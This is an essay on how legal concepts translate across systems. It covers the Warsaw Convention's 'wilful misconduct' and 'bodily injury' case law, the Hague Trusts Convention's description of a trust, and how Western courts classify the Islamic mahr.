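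In 1929, Sir Alfred Dennis, speaking for Britain, told the delegates that English law had no equivalent of *dol*. He offered "wilful misconduct", which he said also covered "acts of carelessness committed regardless of consequences". The conference agreed that the English term corresponded almost entirely to *dol* and *faute lourde*. Mah regrets that the delegates spent their time on legal terms instead of asking which situations should lift the cap.

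At the conference, the English phrase was openly presented as an approximation, but the 1932 statute reproduced it without the explanation. In *American Airlines v. Ulen* (1949), the airline challenged the translation, arguing that *dol* meant fraud or deceit, which would have made the cap much harder to break. The American court rejected this argument and treated Dennis's remark as authority for the English term.

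The translation also changed the second half of Article 25. In French, the reference to an "equivalent" fault allowed courts to add *faute lourde* to *dol*. In English, it added conduct equivalent to wilful misconduct, but English law has no such category, so judges had nothing to apply it to. Mankiewicz thinks the drafters meant the reference to help countries without a concept of *dol*, but failed to say so.

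### The Sabena crash

On 13 February 1955 a Sabena DC-6 flying from Brussels to Rome hit a mountain northeast of the city, killing everyone aboard. It should have been inside an airway ten miles wide, but the crash site was more than 30 miles to the east. Relatives sued Sabena in France and the United States. The original Article 25 governed both claims, and in March 1965 two appeal courts ruled within a week of each other.

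The Paris Court of Appeal ruled first, on 24 March, in *Emery v. Sabena*. The trial judge had found that the pilot failed to use all the navigational aids he had. Mah reports that the appeal judges kept the cap because nobody had proved that the pilot actually knew of the danger, and it was not enough that he ought to have known.

The judges were applying the test of *faute inexcusable*, "inexcusable fault", rather than *dol* itself or even *faute lourde*. A French statute of 1957 had redefined the equivalent fault in these terms, as a deliberate fault by someone who knew that damage was probable and recklessly accepted it without a valid reason. As worded, the French test was now very close to wilful misconduct.

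The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, issued the American ruling on 31 March in *Leroy v. Sabena Belgian World Airlines* (1965). The family of Paul LeRoy, a passenger, argued that the crew committed wilful misconduct by lying about where they were, not by flying off course.

The family's main evidence was a transcript of the radio traffic. At 18:48 the crew asked whether the radio beacon at Viterbo, which marked the airway, was working at full power. Three minutes later they reported having passed it, and the controller cleared them to descend to 5,500 feet, which would have been safe inside the airway. At 18:53 the recording picked up an "undefinable noise", which the family said was the plane's antenna striking trees. By their reconstruction, the plane was more than 30 miles from the beacon when the crew reported passing it, and a witness put the range of a radio compass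 at about 22 miles. The family said the crew had made a false report because admitting they were unsure of their position would have caused a delay.

Sabena disputed the beacon's range, but the jury believed the family. Sabena also argued that the judge should have told the jury to presume that the crew had been careful, since people want to stay alive. The Second Circuit held that the judge did not have to, and let the finding stand. The trial judge had assessed the damages at $205,705, about 25 times the cap. The Second Circuit sent the case back for the damages to be recalculated, but the cap no longer applied.

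For a while, the same crash led to capped damages in France and full damages in the United States. Both courts were looking for some kind of guilty knowledge, even though they applied different terms. In *T. Roland Berner v. British Commonwealth Pac. Airlines, Ltd* (1965), decided the same year, the Second Circuit corrected a trial judge who had thought it enough that a reasonable pilot would have seen the danger. The Sabena courts differed mainly in what they believed had happened. If the Paris judges had accepted that the crew knowingly gave a false position over mountains, they could well have found *faute inexcusable*.

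The French case then went to the Cour de cassation. Lindon, the advocate general who advised the judges, argued that the claimants had to prove actual knowledge. He also saw no reason for French courts to align with American ones. On 5 December 1967 the court quashed the Paris decision, criticising it for relying on a "subjective assessment" of the crew's mistakes. Commentators disagree about whether this meant that judges should infer from the proven facts what a dead pilot knew, or stop asking what he knew and compare him with a careful pilot.

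The Court of Appeal of Orléans, which reheard the case, appears to have taken the second view. Although the crew did not realise they were off course, the court found *faute inexcusable* because they had not used the available aids to check their position, and this finding lifted the cap in France too.

The results now agreed, but the reasons differed more than before. The New York jury had condemned the crew after finding that it lied, while the Orléans judges condemned it even though they found that it was honestly lost. The conduct they described would probably not have been wilful misconduct under the test in *Berner*. Someone who compared only the outcomes would see a conflict in 1965, when the legal tests were similar, and agreement after Orléans, when the tests had diverged.

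### Translation or low caps?

Mankiewicz explains the conflicting decisions under Article 25 in two ways. He thinks the mismatch between concepts would have divided the courts even if every judge had followed the text closely. In his account, judges also stretched the concepts on purpose because they thought the cap was too low. He reports that delegates to a 1955 conference generally believed American and European judges both tended to do this.

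Mah finds that claimants did better in most civil-law courts, because those courts counted *faute lourde* as equivalent to *dol*. If the choice of words had been the main cause of the difference, French courts should have been harder on passengers, since *dol* is narrower than wilful misconduct. The difference came from the reference to national law, which would have caused problems even without translation. German and Swiss courts accepted *faute lourde*. France restricted the exception to *faute inexcusable* in 1957, while Belgian opinion was divided, even though Belgium and France share the French text.

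There is stronger evidence that courts deliberately stretched the Convention in its rules on tickets, where translation was not the problem. An airline also lost the cap if it accepted a passenger without delivering a ticket. In *Lisi v. Alitalia*, American courts extended this rule to passengers who had tickets, because the tickets mentioned the liability rules in "Lilliputian" print. But in *Seth v. B.O.A.C.*, a case about lost luggage, an American court accepted a notice that the Convention applied unless the journey was not international. An English judge had earlier found a similar notice inadequate in a cargo case. American judges seem to have read the document rules more strictly when people had been killed or hurt than when luggage was lost.

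*Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals*, an article on litigation over the Korean airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, supports this explanation. It describes widespread American dislike of compensation ceilings and "largely willing courts". An exception was *Goepp v American Overseas Airlines Inc*, in which a New York appeal court cut an award to $8,300 over the objection of two judges.

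Translation therefore explains fairly little of the Sabena conflict. It probably mattered more in cases like *Tuller*, where the airline had been reckless but meant no harm. Even in those cases, a French court before 1957 could have reached the same result through *faute lourde*. All these terms were vague enough to give a sympathetic judge some discretion, and a jury that had to infer what a dead crew had been thinking had even more.

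### The 1955 repair

Delegates met at The Hague in September 1955 to amend the Convention. They dropped both the named concept and the reference to equivalent faults, and described the conduct instead. Under the Hague Protocol, the cap does not apply if someone meant to cause damage, or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result". This is descriptive paraphrase, the technique later used in Article 2 of the Trusts Convention.

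The description was less neutral than it looked, because its drafters, according to Mankiewicz, believed they were describing wilful misconduct as American courts applied it. The French delegate, Garnault, acknowledged that it fell well short of the French approach to *faute lourde*, but France accepted it as part of a deal that doubled the cap. A French scholar complained that the new exception was a *faute introuvable*, a fault nobody could find, because a pilot would practically have to decide on suicide to commit it.

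The delegates considered whether "knowledge" included what a person should have known. Three voted to require only recklessness, 11 to cover anyone who "knew or should have known", and 13 to require that the person knew. Australia and New Zealand then proposed adding "actual" before "knowledge". The French and Mexican delegates thought this unnecessary because the French *conscience* and the Spanish *sabiendo* already implied actual knowledge, and the delegates left the word out.

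French courts nevertheless adopted the test that had lost the vote. In *Moinot v. Air France*, another case of a plane that hit a mountain, the Cour de cassation approved a comparison with "a normally careful and prudent person". The Swiss Federal Court took the opposite view in 1987, in a case about a Boeing 747 that crashed while approaching Madrid, killing 181 people. The copilot had entered an altitude of 2,382 feet instead of 3,282. A pull-up alarm sounded, but the pilots kept talking calmly until shortly before the crash. The court kept the cap because the claimants had not proved that the pilots were conscious of the probable result.

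The difficulty here is mostly one of proof, so a better translation could not have settled it. *Conscience* and "knowledge" match well enough, and Garnault had explained that the French delegation understood the test to require actual knowledge. But pilots often die in the crash, so judges have to infer what they knew from what they did. Mah accepts such inferences but thinks some courts have credited crews with knowledge they never had.

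The new wording also lost *dol*'s implication that the act was wrongful. The French statute of 1957 excused anyone with a valid reason, but the Hague text has no such exception. Mah imagines a crew that makes an unscheduled landing to save a sick passenger, knowing that the cargo will arrive late and its owners will lose money. Read literally, the text could remove the cap on the carrier's liability even in this case. Drion, the Dutch delegate, raised this problem at the conference, but the delegates did not resolve it.

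A further protocol, signed at Guatemala City in 1971, would have removed the exception for passengers and set a much higher, unbreakable cap. Hickey called it morally indefensible to protect an airline in this way from the consequences of intentional wrongdoing. The protocol needed 30 ratifications to take effect and had 11 by June 1995.

### "Lésion corporelle" and "bodily injury"

Article 17 of the same treaty makes the airline liable for a passenger's death, wounding or any other *lésion corporelle*, which the English version translates literally as "bodily injury". Courts have disagreed about whether the term covers a passenger who was terrified but physically unharmed, even though this translation looks much safer than "wilful misconduct".

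The Supreme Court of Israel allowed such claims in principle in *Air France v. Teichner* (1984), a case brought by hostages from a hijacked flight. It acknowledged that the negotiating history did not address the question. But aviation had developed since 1929, and Israeli and Anglo-American law had begun to compensate mental harm in some circumstances. The court thought the treaty should be read in light of these changes. Its view may not have been strictly necessary to the decision, because it also held that the claims under the Convention had been brought too late.

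In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the passengers had been told their plane would have to ditch in the sea, but it landed safely. The US Supreme Court considered *Teichner* but declined to follow it. Even if compensation for purely mental harm was desirable, the judges wanted convincing evidence that the countries that signed the treaty had intended to allow it. They found none, so the passengers lost.

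Both courts looked beyond the English words, but they disagreed mainly about which period's understanding of the concept should apply. The American judges looked for what the signatories had understood by it, much as historians of the Treaty of Waitangi try to recover what "sovereignty" meant in 1840. The Israeli judges let the concept develop with the law around it. Back-translation would not have revealed this, since "bodily injury" translates directly back into French as *lésion corporelle*.

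An Australian court came closer to replacing the concept with its own. In *Georgopoulos v. American Airlines* (1993), the Supreme Court of New South Wales saw no need to examine the French text. It relied mainly on English and Australian cases about nervous shock, and reasoned that the nervous system is part of the body. It reached the same result as the Israeli court, but through the common-law meaning of the English words.

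A court that excludes purely mental harm must still decide which harm counts as bodily. *Burnett v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* (1973) arose from the hijacking of a flight to Jordan. The federal court in New Mexico refused compensation for mental anguish alone, but allowed it for anguish caused by a bodily injury. In *Rosman*, another American hijacking case, a passenger said that fear had given her a skin rash. The court held that if she proved this, she could recover for the rash and for her distress about it, but not for the fear itself.

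## The trust in countries that have no trusts

In a trust, one person, the *trustee*, holds property but has to manage it for someone else, the *beneficiary*, or for a set purpose. The *settlor* supplies the property. Trusts developed in England and spread to the countries that took their law from it. Most of continental Europe had none in the early 1980s, when work began on a treaty that would require the courts of member countries to recognise foreign trusts.

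The *Note on the application and interpretation of Article 2* (2026), by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the intergovernmental body behind the treaty, describes the origins of the trust. From about the twelfth century, English knights going abroad to fight left their property with someone who would manage it for them. The common law allowed the holder to do almost anything with the property, so a beneficiary with a complaint could only petition the king, and later the Lord Chancellor. The principles that grew out of these petitions, known as the law of *equity*, allow a trustee to be the legal owner of a house while the beneficiary has a separate ownership interest in it.

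The Swiss law professor Luc Thévenoz writes in *Trusts* (2014) that the most important effect of a trust is probably to put the property in a separate pool, which the trustee's creditors, spouse and heirs cannot claim.

### A trustee goes bankrupt

Suppose a grandmother gives a trustee 100,000 euros to hold for her grandson until he is 25. The trustee keeps the money in a separate account and later goes bankrupt, with 50,000 euros of his own and debts of 300,000. Under English law his creditors share the 50,000, and a new trustee takes over the 100,000.

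A judge whose law has no trusts must first characterise the arrangement. The table gives the likely results in simplified form.

| How the court treats the arrangement | What the trustee's creditors can claim | What happens to the 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A trust, as in England | 50,000 | It stays in the fund until the grandson is 25 |
| The trustee's ordinary property | 150,000 | The creditors take it all |
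| The trustee's property, with a contractual duty to pay the grandson | 150,000, shared with the grandson | The grandson is one more creditor and gets 37,500 |
| A gift to the grandson | 50,000 | He owns it now, and the condition about his age may fail |
| An agency contract with the grandmother | 50,000 | It is still hers, so her own creditors or heirs can claim it |

The gift and the agency contract both protect the money from the trustee's creditors. But the gift may override the grandmother's terms, and the agency contract leaves the money exposed to her own creditors.

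In *Harrison v. Schweizerische Kreditanstalt*, Switzerland's best-known trust case, an American had set up a trust without choosing a law to govern it. The default rules led to Swiss law, which had no trusts. As Thévenoz (2003) explains in *Purpose, content and implementation of the Hague Convention on Trusts*, the court converted the trust into a "contractual patchwork" of gifts, to follow Harrison's wishes as far as the law allowed.

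Alfred von Overbeck, another Swiss professor, wrote the treaty's official explanatory report, which Luxembourg's parliament has reprinted. He describes judges in countries without trusts laboriously trying to fit the elements of a trust into their own legal concepts. He thought these countries would benefit from the treaty mainly because it would spare their judges this work.

### Designing a treaty for an unknown concept

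Adair Dyer, who co-wrote the study that prepared the Hague negotiations on trusts, calls the trust "the unknown legal institution" in *International recognition and adaptation of trusts*. Earlier Hague treaties had dealt with smaller gaps, such as divorce, which a few participating countries did not allow, but most of continental Europe had no concept of the trust. This had become a practical problem as the European common market grew, because British and American executives moved to the continent and bought property there but still put trusts in their wills. Local notaries settling their estates then had to deal with a trustee, a figure their law did not recognise.

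The result was the Hague Trusts Convention of 1985, which took effect in 1992. It sets out which law governs a foreign trust, normally the one the settlor chose, and what judges have to do to recognise the trust. It does not introduce trusts into any country's own law.

The French text, HCCH's *Convention relative à la loi applicable au trust et à sa reconnaissance* (1985), is as authentic as the English one, and it borrows the words "trust" and "trustee" from English. It translates "settlor" as *constituant* and "beneficiary" as *bénéficiaire*, presumably because those roles were easier to express in French.

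Like the 1955 amendment to the Warsaw Convention, Article 2 uses descriptive paraphrase. After saying that a settlor places assets under a trustee's control for a beneficiary or a purpose, it lists three characteristics:

- The assets form a separate fund, outside the trustee's own estate.
- Title to them is in the name of the trustee, or of someone else on the trustee's behalf.
- The trustee has the power and the duty to manage them under the terms of the trust, and has to account for doing so.

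Article 2 only sets out what an institution must have for the Convention to apply. Von Overbeck says it does not define the trust. Several delegates opposed a definition, and he thinks one would have been impossible, since there are many kinds of trust and common-law writers disagree about what they have in common.

The description avoids terms that only common lawyers would have understood. An early version called the trust a "fiduciary relationship", referring to the trustee's duties of loyalty. Some civil-law experts objected that *fiduciaire* would mean nothing in French law, so the drafters changed the phrase to "legal relationships". Von Overbeck considers the fiduciary relationship between trustee and beneficiaries the essence of a trust. The delegates gave up the most accurate word so that civil lawyers could understand the description, but kept part of its meaning in the third characteristic.

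### Why recognition needed a list of effects

Some delegates doubted that the Convention needed a chapter on recognition. They argued that other countries would already have to give effect to a trust that was valid under the governing law. Von Overbeck answers that this reasoning works for marriage or sale, which exist in every country's law. A civil-law judge who learned only that a trust was valid and must have effects would not know what to do next.

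Article 11 therefore sets out the effects. In the English text, which the Dutch government publishes in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag inzake het recht dat toepasselijk is op trusts* (1985), recognition means at least that the property is a separate fund and that the trustee can sue, be sued and appear before a notary as trustee. Further effects follow if the law governing the trust provides for them:

- The trustee's personal creditors cannot claim the trust assets.
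- The assets do not enter the trustee's bankruptcy.
- They are not part of the trustee's matrimonial property, or of the trustee's estate at death.
- They can be recovered if the trustee wrongly mixes them with personal property or disposes of them, though the rights of a third party who now holds them may depend on another law.

Without these effects, recognition would not help the grandson. A court could keep the source term "trust" throughout its judgment but apply the concept of ordinary ownership, and so let the creditors share his 100,000 euros.

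### How a state can refuse or limit a trust

Delegates from countries without trusts worried that people would use trusts to avoid local law. Under Article 13, a state may refuse to recognise a trust that is foreign only in its choice of law, its place of administration and the trustee's residence. If the grandmother, the grandson and the money were all in a country without trusts, choosing English law and a London trustee would not oblige that country's courts to recognise the trust.

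Thévenoz calls Article 13 "powerful and dangerous". A court can use it against a trust that breaks no rule of local law, and nobody can predict when it will. He would prefer legislators to decide the matter in advance. The United Kingdom left the article out of its *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, and Italian courts have been very willing to accept foreign-law trusts in purely domestic situations. When he wrote in 2003, nobody had shown that this did any harm.

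Article 15 preserves a country's mandatory rules on matters such as marriage, inheritance and the transfer of title. Suppose the 100,000 euros was all the grandmother had, and the law governing her inheritance reserves half for her children. They could claim 50,000 euros despite the trust. If such rules prevent recognition altogether, the court must try to achieve the trust's purposes "by other means". This is roughly what the Swiss judges did in *Harrison*. The judge still substitutes a gift or contract for the trust, but starts from what the settlor wanted and knows that it is a substitute.

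Article 15 also preserves rules that protect creditors in insolvency, which could conflict with Article 11. A court that read this provision broadly could let the trustee's creditors take the fund. The drafters presumably meant narrower rules, such as those against giving property away to avoid paying debts.

Article 16 allows for rules that a country applies no matter which law governs the case, such as, perhaps, a ban on exporting works of art. Thévenoz mentions a common complaint that the Convention takes three steps forward and two back. He thinks it is fairer to say that the Convention lets each state retreat part of the way if it wants to.

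### The 2026 Note

In 2020 HCCH started the work that led to its Note. A report to its members the following year suggested that civil and common lawyers might still be misunderstanding each other's concepts. In 2024 HCCH surveyed members of STEP, a professional association for trust practitioners, and received answers about six jurisdictions. A working group of government delegates and other experts met online twice in 2025 to revise the text. The Convention had 14 parties, according to HCCH's *1985 Trusts Convention* (2025), a progress report from that January.

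One concern was the first characteristic in Article 2. In the English text, the fund is not part of the trustee's "estate". The French text uses *patrimoine*, a civil-law term for all of a person's assets and debts together. Civil lawyers traditionally held that everyone has a single *patrimoine* and cannot divide it. A reader trained in this view could find it contradictory that a trustee has title to assets outside his *patrimoine*.

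According to HCCH, the Convention requires the assets to be separate but does not require any particular theory of ownership. The English division between legal and equitable ownership meets this requirement, and so does a second *patrimoine* set aside for a purpose.

The French word *patrimoine* could still mislead people about debts. Suppose a trustee orders a roof repair for 20,000 euros, but the trust has only 5,000 in cash. A reader who imagines two sealed *patrimoines* may assume that the builder cannot claim the rest from the trustee personally. HCCH says this depends on the law governing the trust, not on the word. Under English law, the builder normally could claim it.

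The 2025 progress report referred to "divergences in interpretation" between the two texts. The working group replaced this with the more neutral "interpretation", and the Note says that the conceptual difference has caused no interpretive difficulties so far. This may be true, but a survey covering six jurisdictions could easily have missed some difficulties.

### Which other institutions count

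The Convention also covers institutions that are not common-law trusts if they have the characteristics in Article 2. Following von Overbeck, the Note requires them to be "structurally analogous" to a trust. As in Šarčević's test for translations, serving the same purpose is not enough. The Note considers four groups of institutions.

**Contractual arrangements** may qualify, but a contract normally binds only the people who made it, so it cannot protect property from the trustee's creditors without another legal rule. The annex to the Note gives the example of the German *fiduziarische Treuhand*, in which the manager becomes full owner and promises to manage the assets for someone else. The *Treuhand* fails the test in the version submitted to member states for approval, which appears in HCCH's *1985 Trusts Convention* (2026). If the manager goes bankrupt, the person who supplied the assets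 can recover only those they transferred directly to the manager and that the manager kept separate. The grandmother's original deposit might therefore be safe, but shares that the manager later bought with it would not be.

**Institutions with legal personality** own their assets themselves. Article 2 requires the trustee to hold title, so they are outside the Convention.

Foundations vary from country to country, but those with legal personality fail for the same reason. Hungary's entry in the annex shows why translated names are unreliable. In English, one of its institutions is called a "trust foundation" and another a "fiduciary asset management contract". The foundation fails because it is a legal person, while the contract passes because the Hungarian Civil Code separates the assets from the manager's own property and does not allow the parties to agree otherwise.

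The fourth group is the ***waqf***, an endowment in Islamic law. The founder dedicates the income from property to a charitable or family purpose and appoints an administrator. The table compares it with the *fiducie*, which France introduced in 2007.

| Characteristic in Article 2 | *Fiducie* | *Waqf* |
|---|---|---|
| Separate from the manager's own estate | Yes. The manager has to hold the assets apart from personal property | HCCH says no, but in most versions the administrator does not own the assets |
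| Title in the manager's name | Yes. The settlor transfers the property to the manager | Usually no. On HCCH's account, the founder remains the owner in Egypt, nobody is the owner in Jordan, and the *waqf* owns itself in Qatar. In Malaysia an Islamic Religious Council is the registered owner |
| Power and duty to manage | Yes, for a specific purpose and for the beneficiaries | Largely yes. The administrator, usually a public authority, looks after the property and distributes the income |

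The *fiducie* meets the definition of a trust in Article 2 of the Convention, but it would be no use to the grandmother, because French law makes a *fiducie* void if its purpose is a gift to the beneficiary. Even when a court should treat an institution as a trust under the Convention, the institution's name may not be a good translation of "trust" in a will.

HCCH's strongest argument against the *waqf* concerns title. Its answer on the first characteristic is hard to follow, since property that belongs to nobody cannot be part of the administrator's estate. It also objects that public bodies usually run *waqfs* and that their purposes are limited, but Article 2 does not require a private trustee and allows any "specified purpose". The Malaysian version arguably has all three characteristics. The working group accepted at its second meeting that some *waqfs* might qualify, although many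 countries that have them were not represented.

Egypt has two entries in the annex. Its "charitable trust" passes because the Egyptian delegation asked for this at the original negotiations, and its *waqf* fails. But Dyer says that Egypt was able to take an interest in the negotiations because of the *waqf*. The delegation may well have been describing the *waqf* in English terms. If so, both entries refer to the same institution, and HCCH has accepted it only under its translated name.

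### Is the description too loose?

Maurizio Lupoi, an Italian scholar of trusts, complained that Article 2 describes a "shapeless trust". The article does not require legal and equitable ownership to be divided, and it allows the settlor and trustee to create the trust by contract, whereas English law normally requires only the settlor's own act.

In *The civil law trust*, Lupoi proposes a test with five elements. Three of them roughly match Article 2: a transfer of property or a declaration of trust, separation from the trustee's other assets, and a beneficiary or purpose. The other two require the settlor to lose all power over the property and the trustee to have fiduciary duties, especially about conflicts of interest. Article 2, however, expressly lets the settlor keep some powers and refers only to "special duties" imposed by law.

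David Hayton, an English trust scholar who took part in the negotiations, later co-edited a set of European principles that describe a trust more strictly than the Convention does. In their description, as Thévenoz quotes it, a separate trust fund is immune from the claims of the trustee's spouse, heirs and personal creditors. The Convention puts these protections in Article 11, where they depend on the governing law, rather than among the characteristics of a trust.

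HCCH's annex gives the critics some support. France's *prête-nom*, in which someone lends their name to another person's dealings, gets a "yes", but the only evidence is a remark from the 1982 preparatory study that it is "a very weak institution". A Brazilian arrangement also gets a "yes" because a scholar says it performs similar functions to a trust, though HCCH says that kind of similarity is not enough. The German entry is much more rigorous, and Germany had delegates in the working group. HCCH warns that its answers are not conclusive and that some countries have not checked theirs.

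In reply, Thévenoz argues that a stricter description based on English law would almost certainly have failed. Civil-law countries generally have a closed list of property rights that doesn't include equitable ownership. A judge who had to look for equitable ownership there would find nothing, or would choose the nearest local concept. Only words without strong associations in any one legal system could work in all of them. He considers "shapeless" a slight exaggeration. He also sees an advantage in a description that some civil-law institutions can meet, because it answers the complaint that common-law countries are exporting trusts to unwilling neighbours.

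Thévenoz seems right about the choice the drafters faced. The loose definition also does less harm than it could. Most of the protections in Article 11 apply only if the governing law provides for them, so a weak arrangement mistakenly treated as a trust does not gain all the protections of an English trust. But the reliability of a list of features depends on the people who apply it, and the annex shows how unevenly they can do so.

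Lupoi accepts trusts in civil-law countries. He argues that the Convention lets Italians create them at home as freely as the English do, as long as they choose a foreign law that provides for trusts. He also doubts that there is a single "Anglo-American" trust to protect, since the rules differ between England, the United States and offshore financial centres.

### Quebec's fund without an owner

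Quebec's legislature instead created an institution of its own. Under the Civil Code of Québec, a settlor transfers property from his own patrimony to a new one, which exists for a particular purpose and which the trustee agrees to hold and administer. This patrimony is autonomous. Neither the settlor, the trustee nor the beneficiary has "any real right" in it, meaning any property right, so in effect nobody owns the fund.

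If the grandmother had used a Quebec trust, the trustee's creditors would get the same 50,000 as in England, and the 100,000 would stay in the fund. Quebec reaches this result without equitable ownership, but its legislature had to abandon the rule that every patrimony belongs to a person. A judge or translator cannot make that change.

Property in a Quebec trust has no owner, but HCCH finds that the trust seems to meet the criteria of Article 2. Property in a Jordanian *waqf* has no owner either, and HCCH cites this as a reason why the *waqf* fails to meet them. The difference is that under Quebec's code the title documents are drawn up in the trustee's name, and Article 2's criterion on title depends only on whose name the title is in.

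The English version of the code calls this institution a "trust", and the French version calls it a *fiducie*. Both words could mislead readers from elsewhere. An English lawyer would expect the beneficiary to have an ownership interest, and a French lawyer would expect the trustee to be the owner. The article after the definition corrects both expectations by stating that the settlor, trustee and beneficiary have no real right in the property.

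## Mahr and kafala in Western courts: fitting a family's concept to a judge's categories

A judge hearing a divorce, unlike Quebec's legislature, has to use the categories the law already provides. This is difficult when the spouses have agreed on a *mahr*, the money or property a husband promises his wife in an Islamic marriage contract.

A mahr often has a prompt part, which the husband pays at the wedding, and a deferred part, which he owes on divorce or his family owes if he dies. Some contracts let the wife demand it at any time. Raman (2024), in *Enforceability of mahr under a sharīʿa law-based contract in New Zealand*, explains that the Qur'an describes mahr as a gift but that the wife has a right to it. The amount need not match what the husband can afford.

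The deferred part supports the wife once her husband no longer has to maintain her. It also makes divorce expensive for him, which matters where he can end the marriage by a simple declaration (*talaq*) and she cannot. In Iran, a wife can also offer to give up some or all of her mahr if her husband agrees to a divorce, according to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH) in *Wirksamkeit einer aus dem islamischen Rechtskreis stammenden Brautgabevereinbarung* (2026).

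Whether the husband has to pay can therefore depend on how the marriage ends. After a talaq, he normally owes the whole deferred sum. In a *khul* divorce, which the wife seeks with his consent, she normally gives it up. If a religious judge dissolves the marriage (*faskh*) because the husband abused her, she normally keeps her right to it. The details vary between countries and schools of Islamic law.

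Western courts often call the mahr a "dowry" or "dower". A dowry is usually property that a bride brings to the marriage, and dower was a widow's share of her husband's estate, so neither word fits well.

### A promise of 50,000

Suppose a marriage certificate promises the wife $50,000 on divorce, and she files for divorce. The husband owns $300,000 and she owns $100,000. If the local law divides the spouses' property equally, he owes her $100,000 even without the mahr. The table shows the likely results of treating the promise in four ways.

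| Category | What the wife has to show | What she gets for the mahr |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A definite promise that both spouses freely accepted | $50,000 |
| Prenuptial agreement | A promise that also meets special rules on form and fairness | $50,000 or nothing, and she may lose other claims |
| Maintenance | Her needs and his ability to pay | Whatever the judge thinks fair |
| Matrimonial property | That the promise was her asset and his debt when they separated | $50,000, but her share of the other property falls by $50,000 |

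In *Shahnaz v Rizwan*, decided in 1964 and reported the next year, an English court treated a deferred mahr of £1,400 from a marriage in India as a contractual right and awarded the wife the full amount. According to Irwin Mitchell's *Mahr and the English Court System*, the couple married in 1955 and the husband divorced his wife in 1959. When she sued, he argued that the promise was contrary to English policy and morals. The court held that her claim was much closer to a right of property than to maintenance. She would probably have lost if the judge had classed the mahr as a matrimonial right, because English courts then gave no matrimonial relief to couples whose marriage allowed the husband several wives.

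In *Odatalla v. Odatalla* (2002), a wife suing for divorce asked a New Jersey court to enforce the mahr in her marriage certificate, which promised one gold coin immediately and a "postponed" $10,000. The husband objected that a civil court could not enforce a religious document and that "postponed" was too vague. The judge applied "neutral principles of law", meaning secular rules that require no ruling on religious doctrine. A video of the two families negotiating showed an offer and an acceptance, so the judge awarded the wife the $10,000. The judge let her explain what "postponed" meant but did not ask whether a wife who sues for divorce keeps her mahr, so a husband who had understood the promise to apply only if he ended the marriage would still have had to pay.

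Couples can prevent this by writing down the conditions for payment. In the Australian case *Mohamed v Mohamed* (2012), the husband had agreed to pay his wife $50,000 if he ended the marriage, and nothing if she ended it or they parted by consent. A magistrate found that he had ended it, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales upheld the award without considering Islamic law.

The New Zealand case *Salih v Almarzooqi* (2023) concerned a Dubai marriage certificate without such conditions. It promised 500,000 dirhams, about NZ$215,000, on "divorce" or death, and the couple had lived together for only a month. The Court of Appeal held that the promise could bind the husband as a contract under New Zealand law. But the judges wanted to know whether the couple would have understood "divorce" to mean any divorce or only a divorce on certain grounds. Most of the expert evidence was about the law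 of the United Arab Emirates rather than Islamic principles, so they sent the case back. Seeking more evidence is slower than the New Jersey approach, but much more likely to establish what the couple had promised.

In *Khan v Hasan* (2023), a New York appeal court treated a $50,000 mahr as a prenuptial agreement. Two witnesses and an imam had signed the certificate, but New York requires spouses to formally "acknowledge" a nuptial agreement, as they would a property deed. This couple had not, so the wife got none of the money. The judges thought it would be unconstitutional to exempt a mahr from a rule that applies to every other nuptial agreement.

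Rutgers' *Ruling Upends Muslim Marriage Tradition* (2020) reports a similar change in Maryland. A trial judge had enforced mahrs of $492,750 and $225,000 as contracts. The appeals court agreed that courts could enforce a mahr but sent both cases back for the judge to apply a stricter test for prenuptial agreements.

A wife whose mahr is treated as a prenuptial agreement can also lose more than the mahr, because many prenuptial agreements replace the rights that spouses would otherwise have. *Islamic Marriage Contracts in American Courts* (2002) describes *Chaudry v. Chaudry* (1978), in which a New Jersey court refused a Pakistani wife a share of her husband's property, partly because the marriage contract could have given her one and did not. Her mahr was 15,000 rupees, about $1,500. A Californian husband argued similarly in *In re Marriage of Shaban* (2001), where the mahr was just over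 500 Egyptian pounds, but the court found the document too vague to govern the couple's property. FIU Law objects to the comparison because a wife negotiating a mahr does not intend to give up her other claims, and Islamic law has no shared marital property for her to give up. A lawyer or AI model that writes "prenuptial agreement" on a claim form may therefore damage the wife's case.

*Dajani v. Dajani* (1988), a California case, added a further obstacle. A couple had married by proxy in Jordan with a mahr of 5,000 dinars, partly payable in furniture, and the wife later filed for divorce. Her expert said the husband owed the money whoever ended the marriage. His expert, an imam, said she had forfeited it by filing, and the trial judge believed him. The appeal court thought she would lose even if her own expert was right, because the contract would then encourage "profiteering by divorce"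 and be void. Mahr is traditionally a deterrent to divorce, but the judges treated it as an incentive because they considered only the wife's motives. Neither the Arabic contract nor a translation of it was in evidence.

The court valued the mahr at about $1,700, apparently because it inverted the exchange rate. A dinar was worth well over two dollars in the mid-1980s, so the true figure was probably above $10,000. In *In re the Marriage of Donna J. and Albert R. Bellio* (2003), another Californian appeal court said *Dajani* was wrongly decided, because $1,700 could hardly endanger a healthy marriage. It enforced a secular agreement for $100,000, meant to compensate a wife for the support from her former husband that she would lose by remarrying. Its reasoning would probably also cover the *Dajani* mahr at its true value. But Daily Journal's *Why California should stop invalidating Mahr under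 'promotion of divorce' doctrine* (2026), an opinion column, criticizes courts for still using the old objection.

**Maintenance.** An English family judge can take a mahr into account when deciding what one spouse should pay the other, under a statute that covers both maintenance and property. In *A v T* (2004), an Iranian couple separated after seven weeks together. The mahr was 1,000 gold coins, worth about £60,000. After considering the short marriage, the husband's finances and what the wife could have expected in Iran, the judge awarded her £35,000 if he gave her a religious divorce and £60,000 if he refused. The judge used the mahr to press the husband to grant the divorce, much as an Iranian wife might, but the court set the amounts.

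**Matrimonial property.** In *Bakhshi v. Hosseinzadeh*, an Ontario case, the husband had promised 230 gold coins at the wife's request. Law360 Canada's *Marital Property* (2017) says the couple married in Iran in 1985 and the wife began divorce proceedings in 2013. Separation.ca's *The Islamic Marriage Gift Mahr* reports that the trial judge valued the coins at $79,580. The judge ordered the husband to pay $187,075 to equalise the couple's property, which Separation.ca's *Maher Payments and Equalization* describes as "inclusive of the Maher". The Court of Appeal treated the mahr as an ordinary contract, but Law Times reports that it also included part of the marriage contract in the property the spouses must equalise.

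Counting a mahr this way can cancel its value. In the example, the promise reduces the husband's property to $250,000 and raises the wife's to $150,000. He now owes her $50,000 to equalise their property, plus the $50,000 mahr. She receives $100,000 in total, the same amount she would have received with no mahr.

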